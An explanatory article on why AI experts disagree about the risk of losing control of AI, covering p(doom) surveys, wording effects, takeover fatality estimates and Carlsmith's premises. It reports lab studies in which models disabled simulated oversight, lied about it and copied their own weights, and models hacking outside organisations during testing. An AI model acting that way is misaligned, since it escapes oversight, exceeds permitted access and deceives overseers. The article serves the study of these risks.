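# How AI experts disagree about the risk of losing control of AI, and how that divides them on policy

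## What loss of control means and who is disagreeing

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely humanity is to lose control of it, with estimates ranging from almost impossible to almost certain. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher and computer scientist at the University of Louisville, put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99% in a 2024 post on X. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the neural-network research behind today's AI, had put it below 1% on the same site in 2023. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) treats LeCun's figure as effectively zero and cites the two posts as the disagreement that motivated a survey of 111 AI experts. A person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe is informally called their p(doom), though people differ on which outcomes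 and which years they mean.

Neither man has changed his view much since. IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) gives Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance of human extinction within the next century as 99.9%. A day earlier, LeCun had told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The number of nines in Yampolskiy's estimate means little. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* puts it at 99.999999%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

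Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree about whether developers will get more than one chance to make AI safe. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from June 2024, Yampolskiy compares controlling an AI much smarter than people to building a perpetual motion machine. He says developers would have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug on the first try, then keep it free of bugs for a hundred years, because a fatal error would leave nobody to fix it. LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule humanity. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) also reports LeCun's view that AI with proper safety standards is safer to build than a jet.

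### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections in a large artificial neural network, until the network's outputs score well. The resulting weights are the finished product. Developers can test the model but cannot fully predict what it will do.

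Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two ways this fails. First, the training target can be a poor stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, a system can learn the wrong goal even when the training target is sound. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

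Failures of that size threaten nobody. The dispute is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some people expect it to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Easy alignment is the view that ordinary training and testing will keep even superhuman AI aligned, and hard alignment is the opposite view.

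Open weights, which also matter for policy, are a model's learned parameters, published so that anyone can run and modify the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor how customers use the model, close accounts, fix faults or withdraw the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall the model. Releasing a corrected version does not change the copies people have already downloaded, and users can more easily remove the safeguards and work where no one monitors them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes large benefits of open weights for research and for people with few resources.

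A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up any say over who runs the model and for what. This is not in itself a loss of control over AI, since whoever runs a copy may still control it. A situation in which many independent actors can build, run or modify highly capable AI is usually called decentralised AI.

### The forms of loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people can no longer correct or stop them. It is catastrophic if it ends in mass death, extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

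Official definitions of loss of control differ, most importantly on whether people can regain it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared them. The International AI Safety Report counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act does not require that. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader, covering a system that merely "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers. A misbehaving AI office assistant could qualify under the bill but would fall far short of the International AI Safety Report's threshold.

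Stix and colleagues propose sorting events by how much harm they cause and how hard that harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

The events of July 2026 belong near the bottom of that scale. OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Days later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that three of its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), some observers pointed out that people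 had switched off some of the guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic. LeCun said in the interview with Forlini that the agents did what their operators had asked, inside test enclosures that were "leaky and horribly designed". These were local incidents that people could repair. They meet only part of the definition, because the systems acted outside their assigned task but people could still stop them.

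A sudden takeover by misaligned systems would have both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for it. The systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must have a propensity to use that capability, and someone must have deployed them where they can get the access they need to do harm. In laboratory studies, models ordered to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they did. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own weights. The report judged overall that the systems of the time could not combine such abilities well enough to escape control, but its evidence stops before December 2025 and so does not cover the incidents of July.

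People could lose control gradually, without any AI rebellion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and consumers. If AI became cheaper and better in one role after another, firms that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose to firms that did not. Wages would stop being households' main source of income. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies would use their growing economic power to shape the rules, making each further step harder to resist, until people could no longer take back what they had handed over.

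This form does not fit the definition neatly, because each AI system involved may be doing what its owner asked. The argument is that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would therefore not be enough to prevent it. This argument depends on AI continuing to improve without interruption, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies as an assumption of all the gradual scenarios. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their scale because they considered it too uncertain to place. Two people who speak of "losing control" may therefore mean different things, one a sudden takeover by machines and the other a series of small concessions over a century.

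Misuse is deliberate harm done by people with AI that works as they intend. It is a different kind of danger from loss of control, though it often goes by the same name. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. This was misuse because the AI did what its users wanted. The two dangers can overlap, since a person could instruct an AI system to escape human control, and misuse would then cause a loss of control.

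In an AI-enabled human takeover, a person or small group uses AI that obeys them to seize or entrench power. It is the extreme case of power concentration, the gathering of decisive economic, political or military power in a few hands. The AI is aligned, at least from the point of view of whoever gives the orders. Better alignment therefore lowers the risk of a machine takeover but does not, on its own, prevent people from using AI to take over. It may even make a human takeover easier, since an army that reliably obeys is more useful to a would-be ruler.

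### Who the experts are

AI experts know quite different things. Machine-learning researchers, most of them at universities, know how models learn and where they fail today, but many have spent little time on the arguments about future systems. In Field's survey, 70% of the academics had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that intelligent agents with almost any goal will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation. Safety researchers knew that literature well and were somewhat weaker on the harder technical concepts of machine learning. However, the survey included only about ten of them at most, and most came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. People also tend to enter safety research because they already worry about AI, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks.

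Staff of the frontier laboratories see models before the public does, and they know what their colleagues believe and what plans exist. They also work for companies with a great deal of money at stake. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic can testify to what people there think, but says some of the man's other claims are outside his expertise.

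Superforecasters bring a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts rather than a specialism. That record is good evidence that they are careful with probabilities, but no one has a record of forecasting superintelligence. Policy scholars know what laws and agencies can do, and often leave aside how likely loss of control is. Stix and colleagues, for example, decline to estimate it and discuss what governments and companies can decide now, such as where an AI system runs and what it has permission to do.

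Even experts with the same credentials disagree. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio received the same prize for the same body of work, but according to Forlini, LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned.

### From the 2023 statement to September 2026

Worry about losing control of AI is as old as the field. In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control from humans. Industry leaders publicly acknowledged the worry in 2023, when more than 350 researchers and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks. In 2025, California's Senate Bill 53 listed loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier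 developers must report.

The argument reached the general public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) summarises one of his charges, that Anthropic was racing towards superintelligence because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory. The post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that many people took this for either a blunder or a sales pitch, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, although prominent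 researchers had given similar figures for years.

Within days Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Marcus called the talk of extinction absurd and a distraction from harms that AI already causes. Mathematicians also joined the debate. Jacob Tsimerman had announced that summer, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, and he then founded an institute for it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that although he is not an expert, he agreed to advise the institute because he did not know how worried he should be.

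Gowers also shows how a probability can lead to a course of action. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, he calculates, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. The probability people start from depends on their beliefs about control. Yampolskiy believes that nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely, so he considers catastrophe nearly certain and concludes that "the only way to win this game is not to play it". LeCun believes that people can correct AI as it improves, so he puts the chance near zero and opposes slowing development. A person who shares LeCun's confidence in alignment may still fear what a few people could do with obedient machines. That fear leads to a third policy, which is to put capable AI into as many hands as possible.

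## What experts estimate, and how the question changes the answer

Each of these policies is based on a probability, but the estimates people quote often refer to different outcomes and dates. Only estimates for the same outcome and date can show how far the experts disagree.

### The main surveys

In January 2024 newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers to four questions about this risk. Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of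 the human species", and everyone received a fourth about whether the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad". The median answer was 10% for one of the four questions and 5% for the others.

These answers are now dated, since the respondents gave them less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. At the time, they thought machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its methods *FAQ*, written after the 2023 paper was published in a journal in October 2025, still lists the 2024 results as "coming soon".

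In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risks, and 15 people who study existential risk in general. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Individual forecasts varied much more. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% ranged from about one in a million to 37%. For a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the tournament's medians as 2% for superforecasters and 12% for experts.

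The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that repeatedly asks the same panel new questions. The panel includes experts from outside machine-learning research. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 respondents in that round were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

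| Survey and date | Who answered | Outcome | Time limit | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 47% gave 10% or more |
| Same survey | 661 AI researchers | Human inability to control AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | None | 10% | 51% gave 10% or more |
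| Same survey | 655 AI researchers | AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 41% gave 10% or more |
| Same survey | 2,704 AI researchers | "Extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction, assuming that machines come to do every task better than people | None | 5% | 38% gave 10% or more; mean 9% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 95% confidence interval of the median: 0.10–0.75% |
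| Same tournament | AI experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% | 95% confidence interval of the median: 0.49–10% |
| Same tournament | General existential-risk experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 4.75% | 95% confidence interval of the median: 1.9–14% |
| Same tournament | Superforecasters; experts | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2%; 12% | – |
| LEAP, May–June 2026, slow AI progress | Experts on the panel | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.08%; 1%; 2% | – |
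| LEAP, May–June 2026, rapid AI progress | Experts on the panel | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 1%; 5%; 10% | – |

The LEAP forecasters estimated the risk in two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute describes the rapid scenario as about five times as dangerous, which fits the median estimates for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the gap is about twelvefold, though the slow-scenario estimate is very small.

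Both optimists and pessimists on the panel explained this by saying that faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules first. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. AI's share fell to roughly 30% assuming slow progress.

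Each set of medians assumes a particular speed of progress, so neither is an unconditional forecast. Combining them would require a probability for each scenario, and LEAP's figures are easy to misread as those probabilities. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first published as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An update to *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute reworded its results after critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

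AI has also advanced since the panel answered. In the slow scenario, which the institute wrote in 2025, AI in 2030 still rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. But by November 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, could cite hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The medians for rapid progress are therefore probably the better guide now, although that scenario also requires physical skills, which mathematical results don't demonstrate.

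LEAP's outcome includes deaths from misuse that involve no loss of control, such as a terrorist attack with a virus that an obedient AI system designed. But it excludes a bloodless takeover that leaves humanity permanently powerless. Someone who expects gradual disempowerment could therefore give LEAP a very low number and still think that humanity will probably lose control.

### How the outcome changes the number

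Estimates are much higher for smaller disasters. LEAP also asked about a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert thought such an event 62% likely by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, while the general public gave it 35%. The forecasters were mostly thinking of cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

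A survey of 272 experts in late 2025 used a threshold in between. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years. That is far higher than LEAP's 0.08% to 1% by 2030, but "catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). A wave of cyberattacks could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone. The experts also assumed that nobody acts to reduce the risks. When they assumed practical precautions instead, the number of risks with at least a 10% chance fell to five.

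Both experts and superforecasters in the persuasion tournament thought AI was much less likely to cause extinction than mass death. The experts' median estimate was 12% for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and 3% for one that kills everyone. The superforecasters' medians were 2% and 0.4%. Both groups thought that an enormous AI disaster would usually leave survivors.

Estimates also depend on whether the question is about takeover or extinction. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in 2026 that he puts the chance of AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that, if misaligned AI takes over, human extinction is about 25% likely. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover. Either 35% or 9% could accurately be reported as Shlegeris's p(doom). The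 9% includes extinctions that happen well after the ten years, because Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within the following 300 years.

Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that AI systems that held all power and had no reason to spare people would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of covering the planet with industry. But sparing people would probably delay the industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so a slight motive might be enough. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the systems would have one, because they cared a little about humans or because someone else would reward them for sparing people. He puts the chance that a slight motive would fail at around 20%, for instance because rival systems were racing each other and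 could not accept any delay.

After some adjustments, he arrives at a 15% chance of extinction through industrial expansion. He adds about 4% for systems that actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, and about 5% for killing during the takeover itself. Many takeovers that fall short of extinction would still kill a great many people, so he expects a takeover to kill about half of humanity on average. If Shlegeris accepts that figure too, the chance that any given person dies from an AI takeover is about 17%, nearly twice his estimate for extinction.

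Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and very speculative, and each of his inputs is a guess. John Clark Levin, replying on the forum LessWrong, objects that people would fight back rather than wait for factories to displace them. Levin therefore expects either few deaths or extinction, with little in between, and his figures imply that about 89% of people would die in a takeover. Greenblatt thinks a disagreement of this size should rarely change what anyone does, because people would lose control of their future in either case. That is a good reason to ask experts about takeover directly, but most of the large surveys have asked about deaths or combined extinction and disempowerment in one question.

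### What named people have said

In September 2026, two researchers at leading laboratories gave almost the same number for the risk of human extinction from AI. Hubinger put it at more than 10% within a decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and was talking about future AI without proper safeguards. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in a video for a safety nonprofit that there was at least a 10% chance of AI leading to extinction, and called that "ridiculously high". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gives no time limit for Nanda's estimate, and a 10% chance of extinction at any time is a weaker claim than a 10% chance within a decade.

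Within ten weeks, Christiano gave three different figures for the risk from AI over the next year. On 9 September, when he joined OpenAI's board, he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). In a lecture in Toronto on 10 November, he said there was "maybe" a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, whether because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). In a podcast interview published six days later, he said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

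Christiano probably did partly change his mind, since he said that recent progress had alarmed him. But his two estimates also cover different outcomes. A failed takeover that wrecked the economy would count towards his 20% but not his 4%. His estimates depend just as much on what he assumes people will do. In the lecture he said that building AI as fast as possible would make takeover "something like a coin flip", and in the interview that the risk would be well above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that he also told the Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That claim includes no number, but it implies a higher lifetime risk of death than that from cancer or heart disease.

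Lists of famous people's estimates usually leave all of this out. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, reproduce one from Wikipedia, which they describe as estimates of extinction from losing control of superintelligence. It puts LeCun at 0%, Christiano at 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger, above 95%. But in 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%. His figure nearest to 50% was a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within those ten years. More than half of that 46% came from outcomes other than an AI takeover. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* divides it into 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death by other means, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other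 mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia.

The other entries have similar faults. The list gives Amodei's figure as 10% to 25%, with a note that it includes deliberate misuse. Axios quotes him as putting the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, which need not mean extinction. Hinton's figure is 50% on the list but 10% to 20% in Axios. The list may well rank people in the right order, but the size of the gaps between their figures means little.

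Sceptics are harder to compare with other experts because many of them object to putting a probability on the risk. LeCun has given a number, while Marcus has dismissed talk of extinction without giving an estimate of his own. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, an engineer's reply to Hubinger, Gold (2026) argues that a percentage from the head of alignment science at Anthropic sounds to the public like an expert measurement. Nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Christiano agrees with much of this. He describes his own numbers as a way to communicate roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and does not claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates. Even a rough number is more informative than a word like "serious", which could mean anything from 1% to 50%. But collections of published numbers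 leave out many people who think the question is silly, so they make experts as a whole look more worried than they are.

Experts who give low estimates can still take the risk seriously. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, put the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.4%, but he thinks major efforts to understand and reduce it are justified.

### How the wording changes the answer

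In the AI Impacts results, researchers asked how likely human inability to control AI was to cause extinction or disempowerment gave a median of 10%, while those asked about AI advances in general gave 5%. This looks like a mistake in logic, because inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes and cannot be likelier than all of them together. The 2022 survey produced the same medians. Psychologists have found the same effect in other fields, where people often judge a specific story more probable than the general claim that contains it.

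The change in the median makes the effect of naming loss of control easy to exaggerate. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to jump from 5% to 10%. The share of researchers who gave 10% or more was 51% when the question named loss of control and 47% when it did not, and this difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median. The limit of 100 years had an effect of about the same size, lowering the share to 41%, but the median stayed at 5%.

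Answers about dates depended far more on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, but respondents gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The question's format also mattered. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years expected an even chance within 17 years, while the answers of those who were given years and asked for probabilities implied 34 years.

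The largest effect comes from an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023 with the tournament's results. It asked members of the public, not AI researchers or superforecasters, for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

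AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents would behave like this. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to write a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave answers well above 10%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny chance. And researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest, though they should have given lower ones if percentages had merely confused people. These are good arguments about AI researchers, but the experiment still undermines any poll in which the public gives percentages for very rare events. It does not show which format comes closer to what people believe, since an example about lightning may lower answers as much as a percentage scale raises them.

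AI Impacts acknowledges a different weakness in its survey. Three of the questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for extinction itself. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other outcomes in mind. The newspapers that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity left out the disempowerment part of the question.

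### Who chooses to answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them are written from the point of view of people who already fear extinction, and that some require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. He would rather see a careful analysis of each risk than a poll on how much to worry. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone. Some critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that has long campaigned on the dangers of AI.

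Dietterich's point about the assumption that machines will eventually outperform people at everything applies to only one of the four questions, the one about long-run effects. The other three refer only to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", and their medians are just as high. His complaint that respondents did not have to give reasons is harder to answer. AI Impacts itself says that the forecasts are rough and probably not very reliable. It defends the survey by arguing that governments rely on guesses about AI whether they admit it or not, and that the results at least disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

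The other difficulty is who replies. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she usually does when strangers ask her to do extra work. She suspects that junior people and people who want to be heard are more likely to accept. The survey's organisers found that seniority made little difference to the answers. But only 15% of those invited replied, so people who already feared AI could easily be overrepresented, which would make the medians too high.

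AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that researchers worried about AI were not greatly overrepresented among its respondents. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people did not know that extinction would come up. Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the end. Only about 10% said that the effects of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them, which roughly limits how many could have been safety specialists. The group also found that researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher estimates of the risk, so a representative sample might have been more worried. AI Impacts also says that its funders had little influence, because money for such work was easy to find and much of it went on paying respondents to reduce this bias.

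Researchers who had thought about the subject "very little" or "a little" had little reason to seek out a survey on it, and their median was also 5%. This is the best evidence that the result didn't come from committed worriers, and it makes that explanation very unlikely. But it also weakens the result. If people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else, many respondents may have chosen 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" rather than as a considered estimate.

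Choosing respondents for their views has a much larger effect. AI safety mostly attracts people who already worry about AI. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in the field gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

### What researchers worry about most

A team at University College London asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words, without asking for any probabilities. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take the survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 replies. They consider the AI Impacts questions badly framed, because asking experts to predict a catastrophe conceals how varied and uncertain their views are.

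O'Donovan and colleagues received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk made up just over 3%. They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and that public debate gives extinction too much prominence.

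The 3% understates the worry about losing control. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team member who did most of the sorting lists "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together the three categories cover at most 8.4%, since one answer could fall into several of them, and that would still be a small minority.

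A group can give extinction a median probability of 5% even if only 3% of its members fear it most, because the two questions are different. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance thinks it probably won't happen, while false information and lost jobs are happening already, so that researcher can sensibly name misinformation when asked for one worry. The AI Impacts respondents answered similarly. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of researchers chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked lower. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

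The two surveys are hard to reconcile in one respect. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, far more than most of the other worries could plausibly cause. Anyone who firmly believed the 5% figure and calculated the expected loss, as Gowers does, would have a strong reason to name extinction first. Few researchers did so in 2024. Some may have been thinking of disempowerment rather than extinction, or of a date far in the future. Others probably gave a number when asked but otherwise thought little about it.

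## The beliefs that separate high estimates from low ones

People who think the risk through usually base their estimate on several beliefs, each of which others can dispute separately. The route to catastrophe that safety researchers discuss most has four steps: people build AI agents that surpass humans at planning and acting, the agents' goals differ from what their developers intended, nobody corrects the fault in time, and the result is catastrophic and permanent. An expert can calculate the probability of the whole chain by estimating the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the four numbers.

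A worried expert might give the four steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, which multiply to about 20%. A calmer colleague might give them 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, which multiply to about 1%. They differ by a factor of 1.5 on whether anyone builds the agents, 5 on whether the goals go wrong, 2.5 on whether the fault goes uncorrected and 1.1 on whether the result is permanent, for a combined factor of about 21. One would sound alarmed in public and the other dismissive, even though both think superhuman agents are more likely than not and neither is certain about any step.

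Splitting the estimate also helps them decide what to argue about. If the less worried expert accepted the other's figure for goals going wrong, the 1% estimate would rise to about 5%, whereas accepting the other's figure for whether anyone builds the agents would raise it only to 1.4%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) set the pattern for estimates of this kind. Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, asked how likely AI was to seek power and thereby cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument is about systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people.

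Such systems worry him because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to share subgoals. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to win at chess both do better with more computers and more money, and both fail if someone switches them off. A good planner could work this out from its goal and an accurate picture of its situation, without hating humans or fearing death. Unlike radioactive fallout, which is difficult to remove but passive, a power-seeking AI would actively resist the people trying to stop it.

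In 2023 Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, asked a group of superforecasters to estimate the probability of each of the six premises. Open Philanthropy paid for the work. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith compares the group's estimates with his own.

| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
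|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5% |
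| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about building the systems, about the incentives and about alignment. Their figures for those three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. They were more optimistic only about what happens after alignment fails, where their figures multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. They expected misaligned systems to do limited damage, and they thought it very unlikely that even a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a complete loss of human power.

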